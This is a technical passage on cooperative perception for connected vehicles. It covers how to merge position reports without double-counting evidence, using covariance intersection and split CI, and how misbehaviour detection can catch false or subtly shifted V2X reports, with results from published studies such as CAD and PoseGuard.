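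Other evidence favours small corrections when matches are uncertain. *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (Yazgan, Abouelazm and Zöllner, 2026) compares ways to update old features, using real roadside data with an average delay of 300 milliseconds. Correcting only for the known movement of the vehicles gave an AP@0.7 of 62.2. Moving each object's features to its predicted place raised this to 64.5 when the matches came from human annotations, but to 63.1 when the system found them itself. The paper's own method reached 64.0 by starting from the features corrected for vehicle movement and letting a network make limited changes to them, mostly where the detector has found objects.

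## Merging matched reports without counting evidence twice

Once the ego vehicle has matched several reports to one car, it has to merge them into a single estimate with a covariance matrix. Errors in this matrix are easy to overlook, but they affect how much weight the next report gets and whether that report passes the gate.

### Inverse-variance weighting

Suppose the ego vehicle at the junction has corrected the senders' positions, so that A's report puts the car at 31.8 m and B's at 32.1 m, each with a standard deviation of 1 m. The usual rule weights each report by one over its variance:

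1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

x = σ² (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²)

The result is 31.95 m with a standard deviation of 0.71 m. One over the variance is called information, and under this rule the information in the result is the sum of the information in the reports. When the reports describe several quantities, covariance matrices replace the variances and matrix inverses replace the divisions.

Weighting each report by the inverse of its variance gives the weighted average with the smallest error variance, provided that the errors of the two reports are independent. If their correlation is ρ and both have variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance when the errors are independent and leaves it unchanged when they are fully correlated. Inverse-variance weighting always assumes that ρ is zero.

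### Ten copies of one report

If the ego vehicle receives ten copies of A's report and treats them as independent, it adds the same information ten times. The computed standard deviation falls from 1 m to 1/√10 m, or about 0.32 m, although the actual error is unchanged.

The false standard deviation of 0.32 m gives B's report a weight of 1/11 instead of 1/2. When the car comes into view, the ego vehicle's own sensors measure it with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Because of the false 0.32 m, a 95% gate rejects this measurement 47% of the time instead of 5%, and each rejection can create a ghost object.

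*State Estimation* (Li, 2026) calls an estimate consistent if its covariance is at least as large as the true covariance of its error, and overconfident if it is not. Li regards overconfidence as worse than an overly large covariance, because an estimate with far too large a covariance can still improve when new data arrive, while one with a covariance of zero ignores all later data.

Li also shows how quickly two stations can reach that state. They start with the same estimate and take turns sending each other their latest result, which the receiver merges as if it were independent. The covariance falls to 1/2 of its original value, then to 1/3, 1/5, 1/8, 1/13 and on towards zero. After ten messages it is 1/144, so a standard deviation of 1 m becomes 8 cm. Two cars that each send ten messages a second would exchange those ten messages in half a second.

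### How shared errors enter

Exact copies are easy to handle because the ego vehicle can discard a message it has already received, but the reports usually overlap only in part.

This happens when a vehicle merges the data it receives with its own measurements and broadcasts the result. Suppose that A, B and a third car, C, have each measured the car in the side road once, with a standard deviation of 1.41 m. C broadcasts its measurement, and A and B each merge it with their own. Their estimates now have the 1 m standard deviation assumed in the example, but both contain C's measurement. Correctly combining the three measurements gives a standard deviation of 0.82 m. An ego vehicle that treats A's and B's estimates as independent computes 0.71 m, while the actual error of its result has a standard deviation of 0.87 m. If the ego vehicle's merged estimate then gets back to A, the network has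 a loop like the one in Li's example.

Vehicles can share errors even if they never exchange data about the object. Ahmed (2019), in *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations*, attributes common information to multiple communication paths and also to every station using the same motion model. If A and B both assume constant speed and the car has been braking, both place it too far along the road, and the average of their estimates does too.

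Positioning errors have a similar effect over time. Suppose A reports a parked van ten times. Its sensor error has a standard deviation of 1 m and is independent in each report, while its satellite positioning error has a standard deviation of 2 m and stays the same throughout. The average of the ten reports has a standard deviation of √(1/10 + 4), or 2.02 m. Inverse-variance weighting gives √(5/10), or 0.71 m, because it treats all the errors as independent. Cars that locate themselves on the same map can also share an error if the map has a landmark in the wrong place. Escourrou, Al Hage and Bonnifait (2022), in *Decentralized Collaborative Localization with Map Update using Schmidt-Kalman Filter*, handle a related problem for robots that share landmark maps by tracking how the robots' errors are correlated.

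### Covariance intersection

The best-known remedy is covariance intersection (CI), which Julier and Uhlmann introduced for merging estimates whose correlation is unknown. It rests on a short inequality. For any numbers p and q, and any w between 0 and 1,

(p + q)² ≤ p²/w + q²/(1 − w),

because the right side minus the left side equals ((1 − w)p − wq)² / (w(1 − w)), which is never negative.

A merged estimate is a weighted sum of two reports, with weights a and b, so its error is the sum of a times the first error and b times the second. If p and q stand for these two terms, the inequality shows that the variance of the merged error is at most a²σ₁²/w + b²σ₂²/(1 − w), whatever the correlation. That is the variance two independent reports would give if their variances were σ₁²/w and σ₂²/(1 − w). The ego vehicle can therefore enlarge both variances in this way and then apply the ordinary rule.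 With covariance matrices P₁ and P₂, this gives

P⁻¹ = wP₁⁻¹ + (1 − w)P₂⁻¹

x = P (wP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − w)P₂⁻¹x₂).

The bound holds for every w, so the ego vehicle can choose the w that makes P smallest, usually measured by its determinant or its trace (the sum of the diagonal). If the two reports are copies, P₁, P₂ and P are all equal. Shan and colleagues merged three estimates with CI, then merged the third one in again ten more times, and the result did not change.

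In a two-dimensional example, A measures the car's position with a variance of 1 m² along the side road and 4 m² across it. B views the car from the side and has variances of 4 m² along the road and 1 m² across it. Inverse-variance weighting gives a variance of 1/(1 + ¼), or 0.8 m², in each direction. CI with w = ½, the best choice here, gives 1.6 m².

Both methods calculate the same position, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in each direction, and differ only in the stated variance. If the errors are independent, naive merging's 0.8 m² is correct. If they are fully correlated, the actual variance is (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2)², or 1.44 m². Naive merging understates this by nearly half, while CI's 1.6 m² still covers it. However, CI's variance along the road is larger than the 1 m² of A's report alone.

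In one dimension, the information after CI is w/σ₁² + (1 − w)/σ₂². This is a weighted average of the information in the two reports, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. The best choice of w is 0 or 1, so CI keeps the more precise report and ignores the other. If the reports are equally precise, as A's and B's are, the standard deviation stays at 1 m.

### What caution costs

If ten reports with a standard deviation of 1 m are independent, merging them could reduce the standard deviation of the car's position along the road to 0.32 m. Covariance intersection (CI) leaves it at 1 m. Ahmed explains the loss by splitting what each vehicle knows into a common part and a part that only it has. CI counts the common part exactly once, whatever the weight w is, but it weights the parts that only one vehicle has by w and 1 − w.

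CI also needs a search for the best w each time it merges two estimates. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues review faster versions in *Environment-aware Optimization of Track-to-Track Fusion for Collective Perception*. One sets w to the trace of P₂ divided by the sum of both traces. For variances of 1 and 4 m² in one dimension, this gives w = 0.8 and a merged variance of 1.18 m², slightly worse than the first report alone. Volk and colleagues also note that CI is not always optimal for three or more estimates.

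CI's guarantee holds when the correlation between reports is unknown, but not when a sender understates its own error covariance. Volk and colleagues illustrate this with two correct reports of a car travelling at about 9.3 m/s and a forged report that gives its velocity as −25.3 m/s, with a covariance whose trace is a tenth of that in the correct reports. The merged velocity is −7.95 m/s, so the car appears to be travelling in the opposite direction.

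They also simulated merging reports with CI on a foggy highway and a clear one. In clear conditions, raising the number of cooperating vehicles from one to ten doubled recall, the share of real objects found, from 14% to 28%. Precision, the share of reported objects that were real, fell from 72% to 57%. They then discarded reports whose stated accuracy was implausible for the distance and weather. With ten vehicles, their strictest filter raised precision to 73% but lowered recall to 18%.

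In highway simulations by Mohammadisarab and colleagues, CI also did not prevent positions from becoming less accurate as more vehicles shared data. The team attributes this to noisy inputs, and some of the errors come from reports matched to the wrong car. CI cannot correct either problem.

### Subtracting what two vehicles share

An ego vehicle that knows exactly what two estimates have in common can do better than CI. The information matrix filter adds the information in both estimates and subtracts the shared part:

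P⁻¹ = P₁⁻¹ + P₂⁻¹ − P₀⁻¹,

where P₀ is the covariance of the shared estimate. In the example with car C, the information is 1 + 1 − ½, or 1.5, which gives the correct standard deviation of 0.82 m. The position formula subtracts C's measurement in the same way, so the ego vehicle needs the measurement itself as well as its accuracy.

Ahmed describes channel filters, which keep a record of what each pair of stations has exchanged. They give exact results if the links form a tree, in which only one path joins any two stations, or if every station exchanges data with every other. In any other network, each station has to track the origin of every piece of information it has merged. Cars that broadcast to whoever is in range, lose messages and drive away do not form either of these two networks. Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues, in *Decentralized Data Fusion*, call such record-keeping generally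 cumbersome or even impossible. Shan and colleagues add that the CPM has no fields for a communication history.

Subtracting evidence that has already been counted is more practical within one vehicle, because the designer knows which sensor supplied which data. *Track-to-Track Fusion Using Split Covariance Intersection Filter-Information Matrix Filter (SCIF-IMF)* (2013) uses this subtraction to handle the dependence between each sensor's successive estimates.

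The ego vehicle can avoid that overlap over time without keeping records by rebuilding its picture from each sender's latest estimate, so that A's current estimate is never combined with its earlier one. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier work in which fusion without a stored global track did better than fusion with one and came close to the optimum. Rebuilding the picture this way does not remove the overlap between different senders.

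### Labelling the origin of data

A receiver can use labels to recognise that two reports have a common source. Klupacs, Gostar and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Distributed Complementary Fusion for Connected Vehicles* for vehicles that pass object lists on to their neighbours over several rounds. Each object's label contains the time of its first detection, a number and the identity of the vehicle that first detected it. Without that identity, two vehicles that detect different objects at the same moment may give them the same label, and a receiver would merge them.

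The same object can still get two labels, for example when a second vehicle detects it before receiving the first vehicle's report. The receiver therefore merges objects whose estimated positions are very close and keeps the older label.

The simulation had ten vehicles in a 200 m by 200 m area. Each vehicle had a radar with a range of 50 m, and a fixed radar covered 120 m. The vehicles passed on their lists in three rounds at every time step. Without the longer labels and the merging step, they persistently overestimated the number of objects. With both, their count was nearly always right, apart from errors when vehicles left the area.

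This is good evidence that the method avoids counting an object twice, but weaker evidence that it avoids counting evidence twice. The method merges two estimates of a position by pooling the sample points that represent them. Pooling copies of the same estimate doesn't narrow the spread, so the merged estimate doesn't become overconfident about position, but each copy still raises the probability that the object exists. On real roads, labels would also conflict with privacy, because the identity in them would stay the same after a vehicle changed its pseudonym.

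### Sending only a vehicle's own measurements

Most of the overlap between senders would disappear if each one reported only what its own sensors had just measured. The ego vehicle could then merge A's, B's and C's measurements once each and reach 0.82 m. The framework by Shan and colleagues accepts both individual detections and tracks, which are estimates a sender has built up over time. It merges detections with a Kalman filter, as if they came from the ego vehicle's own sensors, and merges tracks with CI. The ego vehicle then broadcasts its own updated tracks.

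They compared the two kinds in a simulation with four connected vehicles, one roadside unit and nine pedestrians in a grid. The sensors had a standard deviation of 0.2 m in each direction. The vehicles knew their own position to 0.25 m and their heading to half a degree, while the roadside unit's position was almost exact. Vehicles always sent tracks, and the roadside unit sent either tracks or detections. The table gives the computed standard deviations in the first vehicle:

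| Pedestrians | Roadside unit sends tracks | Roadside unit sends detections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seen by the first vehicle | about 0.12 m | about 0.11 m |
| Seen by the roadside unit but not by the first vehicle | 0.42 to 0.45 m | 0.17 to 0.18 m |
| Seen by neither | 0.48 to 0.59 m | 0.47 to 0.59 m |

Detections from the roadside unit more than halved the filter's computed uncertainty about pedestrians the first vehicle could not see. These figures are not measured errors, and 0.17 m is suspiciously small. The first vehicle has to use its own position, which it knew only to 0.25 m, to place such a pedestrian relative to itself. Repeated detections can reduce the total uncertainty below 0.25 m only if the vehicle's position error changes at random from one message to the next. Real satellite errors change slowly, so some of this gain would probably be overconfidence.

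Shan and colleagues do not recommend that vehicles send detections as well as tracks. Tracks include speed and heading and summarise a whole history in one message. If vehicles sent only detections, a connected vehicle without sensors could contribute nothing, information would travel only one hop, and every receiver would have to process the same data again. Wolf and colleagues also note that tracks need less bandwidth than measurements but give less accurate results.

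A receiver must know whether it has received tracks or detections, because a Kalman filter that treats tracks as detections repeatedly counts the sender's old measurements. The optional links between objects and sensors in the Collective Perception Message (CPM) would help, but they do not show whether an estimate also contains data from other vehicles.

### Split covariance intersection

Split covariance intersection lies between inverse-variance weighting and CI. Each sender divides its covariance into a part D that may be correlated with other estimates and a part I that is certainly independent. The receiver enlarges only the first:

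P₁ = D₁/w + I₁

P₂ = D₂/(1 − w) + I₂

The receiver then merges the two estimates by the ordinary rule. If both D parts are zero, this is inverse-variance weighting, and if both I parts are zero, it is CI. Li proves that the result is consistent for every w, provided the split is correct. The receiver must also calculate a new split for the merged estimate before passing it on.

In the example with car C, half of the variance in A's estimate comes from C's measurement and half from A's own, and the same holds for B. With w = ½, each variance becomes 0.5/0.5 + 0.5, or 1.5 m², so the merged variance is 0.75 m². The methods compare as follows:

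| Method | What the ego vehicle must know | Computed standard deviation | Actual standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse-variance weighting | Only the two estimates | 0.71 m | 0.87 m |
| Covariance intersection | Only the two estimates | 1.00 m | 0.87 to 1.00 m, depending on w |
| Split covariance intersection | How much of each error may be shared | 0.87 m | 0.87 m |
| Subtracting shared information | C's measurement and its accuracy | 0.82 m | 0.82 m |
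| Merging measurements only | All three measurements | 0.82 m | 0.82 m |

Split CI suits positioning errors because a CPM gives the sender's own position uncertainty separately from that of each object. Suppose two reports each have an independent sensor error of 2 m and a positioning error of 1 m that they may share. The estimated error of the merged position is 1.58 m with inverse-variance weighting, 2.24 m with CI and 1.73 m with split CI. The split CI estimate is exactly right if the positioning error is the same for both reports.

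In *Data Fusion with Split Covariance Intersection for Cooperative Perception*, Bonnifait, Lima and colleagues (2021) studied split covariance intersection for merging data from other vehicles, and they regard reuse of the same information as a main problem. Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2024), in *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation*, extended the method to use what is known about the correlated parts of the errors instead of treating all the correlations as unknown. Existing CPMs have no field for the split between correlated and independent errors, so a receiver would have to infer it.

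### How overconfidence shows in tests

Most published experiments cannot show whether a merged estimate is overconfident. Shan and colleagues also tested their framework in the driving simulator CARLA, where two automated cars exchanged tracks of three pedestrians near a junction ten times a second. One car started to give way 1.7 seconds before its own sensors could detect the two pedestrians crossing its path. In a lab trial, an automated car that did not use its own sensors for driving stopped for a pedestrian based on data from a connected car and a roadside unit. Both tests show that the system works, and the computed uncertainties did not collapse despite the repeated exchanges. But the team did not compare the actual errors with the computed covariances. Mohammadisarab and colleagues measured the errors but did not compare them with the covariances either.

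To check the computed variance, the tester divides each squared error by it. The average should be about 1 for each quantity estimated. If ten copies of A's report were counted as independent, the average would be 10. The 95% interval would extend only 0.62 m on either side of the estimate and would contain the car's true position 46% of the time. This test requires the true positions, so it works only in simulation or with specially equipped vehicles.

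On the road, a vehicle can check its calibration by comparing each new measurement with the value it predicted. The squared difference divided by its expected variance is the normalised innovation squared (NIS), which has the same form as the d² used for matching. For a single quantity, NIS should also average about 1. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends logging it to monitor calibration. This check is less sensitive than one that uses true positions, because noise in the new measurement hides part of the problem. After ten copies, an independent report with a standard deviation of 1 m would give an average NIS of only 1.8.

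Copies, by contrast, lower the average. A report that repeats what the ego vehicle already has agrees almost perfectly with the prediction, so its NIS is close to zero. If 45% of incoming reports are copies and the rest are independent, the overall average is about 1 and the fault cannot be detected from it. The ego vehicle therefore has to log NIS separately for each sender and treat values that stay far below 1 as a warning too.

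## Finding reports that contradict each other

The merging rules work only when all the reports can be true together. At the junction, the ego vehicle can merge A's and B's reports of a car on the side road, but roadside unit R reports the same stretch as free, and no weighting can reconcile that with the other two reports. The vehicle has to find such conflicts before it relies on the merged picture.

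Engineers call this misbehaviour detection. ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026) defines misbehaviour as sending false or misleading information, whether on purpose or not, so the term covers a car with a misaligned camera as well as a hacked one. The standard sorts checks into five classes by the evidence they need. One class compares messages with local knowledge such as a map, which can expose a car reported inside a building. The other four compare messages with physics, with the sender's past, with the ego vehicle's sensors and with other messages:

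| Evidence | Example of a contradiction | What the check misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One message | An object beyond the sender's stated sensor range | A false object in a possible place |
| The sender's earlier messages | A car that moves 6 m in 0.3 s at a reported 5 m/s | A false track that obeys physics |
| The ego vehicle's sensors | A car reported where lidar finds empty road | Anything outside the ego vehicle's view |
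| Other senders | A car where another sender reports free road | Places that only one sender can see |

### Checking a sender against itself

The simplest checks need only one message. ETSI's examples for awareness messages include checking for a speed or acceleration too high for the type of vehicle, a curve too tight for it, and reversing too fast. In the chipmaker Qualcomm's threat assessment *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service*, Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues (2021) expect such limits to work for the objects in perception messages too.

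A perception message can also describe the area that the sender's sensors cover, and every object the sender detects should lie inside it. If A states a range of 80 m and lists a car 120 m away, either the range or the object is wrong. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues (2026) also account for blocked views. They divide the road into a grid, place the sender on it and work out which cells it can see past the objects around it. If the sender reports an object in a cell it cannot see, they treat the object's position, the sender's position or both as untrustworthy.

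Honest senders can fail this check. A sender that predicts a car's motion may keep the car on its list for a moment after the car disappears behind a van. A sender that forwards objects reported by other stations will also list objects beyond its own range.

A dishonest sender can pass the check by lying about its sensors. Ansari and colleagues describe an attacker whose sensors reach 100 m but who claims a range of 200 m and reports an object at 190 m. A receiver cannot refute this on its own. They suggest adding a vehicle's sensing capabilities to its security certificate, so that the sender cannot simply invent them.

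A receiver can detect sudden jumps by comparing a message with earlier ones from the same sender. Suppose A reports a car 30 m from the junction, approaching at 5 m/s, and 0.3 seconds later reports it at 24 m. At that speed, the car should be at 28.5 m, so the gap is 4.5 m. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 1 m, the squared gap divided by its variance is 4.5²/2, or 10.1, well above the 95% limit of 3.84. A's satellite positioning error hardly matters, because it is nearly the same in both messages.

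ETSI lists similar checks for heading, acceleration and rate of turn, and for fields that should never change. According to Ansari and colleagues, a change in an object's size may also reveal that an attacker has reused a known object's identifier for an invented one. However, the ego vehicle loses a sender's history whenever the sender changes its pseudonym.

These checks are weak against a false track that obeys physics. In the SixPack attack, a car broadcasts an emergency stop while it drives on, then moves its claimed position smoothly back to its real one. Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative misbehavior detection algorithm*, tested a widely used set of plausibility checks, F²MD, against this attack, using the setting that worked best against it. They simulated traffic in Luxembourg with 536 vehicles, 27 of them attackers. When a tenth of the honest vehicles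 ran the checks, only slightly more than 40% of the flagged messages were false. When all of them did, only about 23% were, so most alarms concerned honest cars.

### Checking a sender against sensors

Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues then checked awareness messages against sensors at traffic lights. For each message that claimed a position within 100 m of a traffic light, the system looked for a detected vehicle within 2 m of that position and raised an alarm if there was none. It raised no false alarms, whether it used 4 or all 43 traffic lights. Its best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.94. With no false alarms, this means it caught about 89% of the false messages.

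The check probably raised no false alarms because the simulated positions were accurate. With the satellite error that Mohammadisarab and colleagues assumed, a standard deviation of 2 m in each direction, an honest car would be more than 2 m from its claimed position 61% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m, this would almost never happen. Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues note that satellite positions can be 1 to 5 m off among tall buildings. Their check also accepts a false position if any real vehicle is there.

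An ego vehicle can check a report against its own sensor data. ETSI's examples include comparing a sender's claimed size and direction with what the sensors measure. The strength and arrival angle of the radio signal also show roughly where the transmitter is.

But the ego vehicle at the junction cannot see the side road, so it can test R only indirectly. If R's positions for parked cars near the junction match the ego vehicle's own measurements, R's position and clock are probably accurate. This is weak evidence that R is right about the side road, because a van may block R's view there or an attacker may have falsified the report for a single spot. Ansari and colleagues point out that a receiver can check a false report of free space with its own sensors only once it can see the place, which may be too late.

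### Comparing free space, step by step

The ego vehicle can compare reports from senders with overlapping views, even in areas it cannot see itself. Object lists alone are a poor basis for this comparison because a sender that sees an empty road has no object to report, so the ego vehicle also needs to know which areas each sender can see.

Assume that R's sensor covers the side road up to 50 m from the junction, and that the ego vehicle has corrected A's and B's positions. A now places the middle of the car at 31.8 m and B at 32.1 m, each with a standard deviation of 1 m. The car is 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide. The comparison then works as follows:

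1. **Align the reports in time.** The ego vehicle moves the reported car forward to the present. It also shrinks R's free area, because a car at 50 km/h could have driven 4.2 m into it from the far end in 0.3 seconds.
2. **Draw a map for each sender.** Each place is occupied, free or unknown. A's map has a car from 29.55 to 34.05 m, and B's has one from 29.85 to 34.35 m. Anything hidden behind the car is unknown. R's map is free along the whole stretch.
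3. **Allow for errors.** At the 95% level, A's car lies somewhere between 27.6 and 36.0 m, and B's lies between 27.9 and 36.3 m. R reports all of this as free, so ordinary position errors do not explain the conflict.
4. **Overlay the maps.** Free road in one map conflicts with an object in another, but unknown road conflicts with nothing. A's and B's cars overlap along 4.2 m of their 4.5 m length, so they agree. Each conflicts with R over the whole area of the car, 8.1 m².
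5. **Ignore small conflicts.** Two honest outlines rarely match exactly, so the ego vehicle disregards conflicts below a minimum area.
6. **Look for a blocked view.** If another report puts a van between R's sensor and the car, the ego vehicle changes the area behind the van from free to unknown in R's map, and the contradiction disappears.

The positions have to be corrected before the reports are checked for contradictions. With the uncorrected reports of 30 m and 34 m, the car A reports ends at 32.25 m and the car B reports begins at 31.75 m. If B looks up the side road from the junction, its map shows free space up to 31.75 m, including 4 m of the place where A reports a car. The difference in position would then look like a disagreement about whether the car exists.

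If only A and R had reported, the ego vehicle would know that one of them was wrong but not which one. B's report agrees with A's, so R is outnumbered two to one. Antonopoulos and colleagues distinguish one-against-one conflicts from one-against-more conflicts, and treat the latter as stronger evidence that the lone sender is unreliable. They measure a conflict's severity by the number of grid cells in dispute. They also check the positions that connected vehicles report for themselves. If a vehicle claims to be where others can see it, the others should detect it.

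The count is only meaningful if the witnesses are independent. If B merely repeated A's observation, the conflict is still one against one.

### Conflicts in a probability grid

Antonopoulos and colleagues combine the maps by Bayes' rule. Every cell starts with a 50% probability of being occupied, and each sender that can see the cell raises or lowers that probability according to how reliable its detector is. They treat a cell as unreliable if its probability ends up neither high nor low, which happens when no sender saw it or the senders disagreed.

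Looking for uncertain probabilities may miss a conflict when more senders are on one side. Suppose each sender reports an occupied cell as occupied 90% of the time and an empty one as occupied 5% of the time. If A reports a car and R reports free road, the probability of a car is 65%, which is uncertain. If B also reports the car, the probability rises to 97% and no longer looks uncertain, although R still disagrees. The ego vehicle therefore has to record conflicts separately from the probabilities.

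Antonopoulos and colleagues proposed their conflict checks but did not measure how many false reports the checks catch. Their experiment tested the combined map at a roundabout, using the driving simulator CARLA together with a real vehicle, and left out radio losses. The table compares one vehicle with six connected ones:

| | One vehicle, no position error | Six vehicles, no position error | One vehicle, 2 m error | Six vehicles, 2 m error |
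| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the area seen | 24% | 86% | 24% | 86% |
| Occupied cells found | 82% | 94% | 72% | 81% |
| Cells marked occupied that really were | 94% | 88% | 74% | 70% |

Six vehicles found more occupied cells than one at every level of position error, but their score fell more as the error grew, by 13 points compared with 9 for the single vehicle. The team nevertheless describe cooperation as more tolerant of position errors. With a 2 m error, 30% of the cells that six honest vehicles marked as occupied were actually free. A cell-by-cell comparison would therefore produce many false conflicts unless it allowed for position errors.

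### A defence based on shared maps

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed test of the free-space comparison. In its system, Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), every vehicle shares a map of free, occupied and unknown areas in addition to its normal perception data.

A vehicle builds its map from a lidar scan. It removes the points that hit the ground or lie off the road, outlines each remaining cluster of points, and marks the outlined area as occupied. It then divides its surroundings into thin sectors. In each sector, it marks the road as free up to the nearest object and unknown behind it. In the team's implementation, everything more than 50 m away is also unknown. The vehicle includes each object's motion with the map so that receivers can align the maps in time.

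The receiver first compares the maps with each other and removes disputed areas from the combined map, except where its own sensors cover them, because it trusts its own map. It then compares the combined map with the fused list of objects. An object in free space may be fake, and an occupied area without an object may contain a car that an attacker has hidden. The receiver needs the second check because an attacker can send a false map that matches everyone else's, while the false object still appears in the fused list.

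They tested CAD in simulation on 300 cases of invented cars and 300 of hidden cars. Each case had three to five connected vehicles, one of them the attacker, and the false or hidden car was within 30 m of the victim. The table shows the share of wrong detections that CAD found, including ordinary perception mistakes:

| Data shared and attack | Ego vehicle's map only | Shared maps | False positive rate with shared maps |
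| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw data, invented car | 71.7% | 80.9% | 2.0% |
| Raw data, hidden car | 24.0% | 38.0% | 5.6% |
| Features, invented car | 70.4% | 80.1% | 2.0% |
| Features, hidden car | 28.7% | 42.5% | 2.2% |
| Object lists, invented car | 78.1% | 84.8% | 2.7% |

The table has no row for attacks that hide cars from object lists because they succeeded in only 0.3% of cases. Omitting a car has no effect if even one honest vehicle reports it. For object lists, the check mainly has to catch invented objects and, where senders also report free space, false claims that the road is empty.

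The paper's headline result is that CAD detects 91.5% of attacks with a 3% false positive rate. In its detailed results, CAD detects 81% to 84% of the new attacks when only detections at the targeted spot count. The table's rates for hidden cars are low mainly because they include ordinary, non-malicious detection failures beyond the maps' 50 m range.

Even a false positive rate of 3% is high for everyday driving. If one object in 1,000 were false and CAD caught 80% of the false ones, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be right. Small road users are harder still. CAD detected 78% of invented pedestrians with a false positive rate of 14.5%, and 38% of hidden ones with a rate of 13.9%. (The paper prints the labels of these two rates in reverse order.)

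CAD also depends on accurate timing and positions. The team delayed half of the scans by 100 milliseconds. Without correction, the detection rate was 35% for invented cars and 15% for hidden ones, at a false positive rate below 5%. Aligning the maps by the objects' motion raised these rates to 60% and 40%. Position errors made little difference, but the team tested only errors up to 0.2 m, a tenth of the satellite positioning error in the highway simulations.

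The whole process took 92 milliseconds, fast enough to make a new map with every lidar scan. Each map takes about 10 KB, 25 times the size of the 400-byte packets that Todisco and colleagues tested for object lists. At ten maps a second, a vehicle would send 100 KB/s, mostly to describe empty road.

CAD cannot work where no honest vehicle sees the disputed place. In the simulations, maps from honest vehicles covered 95.6% of the area within 30 m of the victim, but a side road between buildings may be visible to only one vehicle. Each additional attacker lowered the detection rate by about 5%.

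### Small shifts that pass the checks

The 2023 results have since proved too optimistic. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) tested CAD against attacks that slightly shift a real car's apparent position instead of inventing or hiding a car. Zhang and Mao also worked on the 2023 paper.

CAD ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 m² so that honest errors do not trigger alarms. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, a false position stays below this limit if it is off by up to 0.6 m sideways or 1.5 m lengthways, because most of the false outline still overlaps the real car.

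Small shifts can matter because the ego vehicle estimates speed from successive positions. Suppose three reports, 0.1 seconds apart, place a car in the next lane 0 m, 0.25 m and 0.5 m too close to the ego vehicle's lane. The car then appears to move sideways at 2.5 m/s. If the ego vehicle extrapolates this for two seconds, it predicts that the car will move 5 m, more than the width of a lane. Tracking software smooths out part of the error, but in the experiments, false shifts of at most 0.5 m in each frame typically led to errors of 3 to 5 m in the predicted path.

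The study tested this with complete driving software in CARLA. Shifting a car towards the ego vehicle's lane caused unnecessary braking in 9 of 12 runs, and shifting a stopped car out of the lane delayed braking in 4 of 10.

At a false positive rate of 5%, CAD detected 47% to 73% of the strongest attacks when they shifted a car by 0.5 to 2 m, but only 4.6% when the shift was smaller. On real recordings, it detected only 21.5% even with the larger shifts, because maps built from real lidar data disagreed considerably even without an attack. Four other published defences detected no more than about 10%. Two of them compare whole feature maps, in which one shifted car changes less than 0.04% of the data.

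The proposed remedy, PoseGuard, selects individual objects that might affect the ego vehicle's path and checks whether the fused position of each differs from the one that the ego vehicle's sensors give. If the positions differ, PoseGuard compares the senders' features for that object alone. It detected 58% to 84% of the gradual attacks in simulation and about half on real recordings, at a false positive rate of 5%. It relies mainly on attackers amplifying their false features to outweigh those of honest senders. Without amplification, the attack succeeded less often, in 42% to 68% of the simulated cases, and PoseGuard's detection rate fell to between 9% and 15%.

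PoseGuard does not fully apply to object lists because they contain no features. It also requires the ego vehicle's own view of the object, but the ego vehicle has no view or features of an object on a hidden side road.

With errors of 1 m in each report, a shift of 0.5 m gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of only 0.125, so the usual gate accepts it. Averaging the gap over many messages would reveal a constant shift, but would take about 31 messages, or three seconds at ten messages a second. Comparing the speeds in the object lists can detect the attack sooner. Suppose the false report contains a sideways speed of 2.5 m/s to match the shift, and an honest sender reports zero, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. The squared distance is then 12.5, far above the limit of 3.84. But speed is optional in a CPM, so the attacker can leave it out. The ego vehicle could then estimate the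 speed from the reported positions, with less certainty, or give less weight to an object without a stated speed.

The ego vehicle can also check whether the other objects the sender reports are shifted in the same way as the disputed car. An error in the sender's positioning would shift them all, so a shift in one car alone suggests a detection fault or a deliberately false report.

### Fewer duplicates leave less to compare

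All comparisons between senders need overlapping reports, which duplicate filters are designed to remove. Ansari and colleagues pointed out this conflict in 2021. Most of the defences they recommend need redundant information from honest vehicles or additional sensors, so these defences work only if the standards allow redundancy.

In one assessment, the highest-rated danger was an attacker who reports a false distance to an object, for example 100 m instead of 10 m. The suggested defence was to compare the report with those of several other vehicles, which is impossible if only one vehicle reports each object.

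Filtering would also change the conflict at the junction. If B had dropped its report as a duplicate of A's, the ego vehicle would have one report of a car and one of free road, and the probability in the earlier example would fall from 97% to 65%.

Filters also make it harder to interpret missing objects. Ansari and colleagues propose that if A reports an object in an area that both A and B perceive, B's message should list it too. If B's message omits the object, A may have invented it or B may have suppressed it, so both become more suspect. Under the European filtering rules, however, an honest B may leave out an object it sees clearly, and the ego vehicle may have missed B's last report of it. The ego vehicle can wait for a later message, but the gap can last ten seconds under ETSI's suggested limit, and it will reach the junction in 4.3 seconds.

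American senders transmit every object they detect, so when an object is missing from an SDSM, the receiver knows that the sender did not detect it. Without a description of sensor coverage, however, the receiver does not know whether the sender could have detected it. The receiver of a CPM may know that the sender could see the object's location, but not whether the sender detected the object and left it out of the message.

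An attacker can also use filters to stop honest senders from reporting cars. Ansari and colleagues describe a roadside unit that does not report cars whose awareness messages it receives. An attacker could send awareness messages on behalf of other cars, which would make the unit drop them from its list. Ansari and colleagues rated the risk as low because other vehicles would still know about those cars, but this reason is weaker if the other vehicles filter their reports too.

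### Keeping enough evidence

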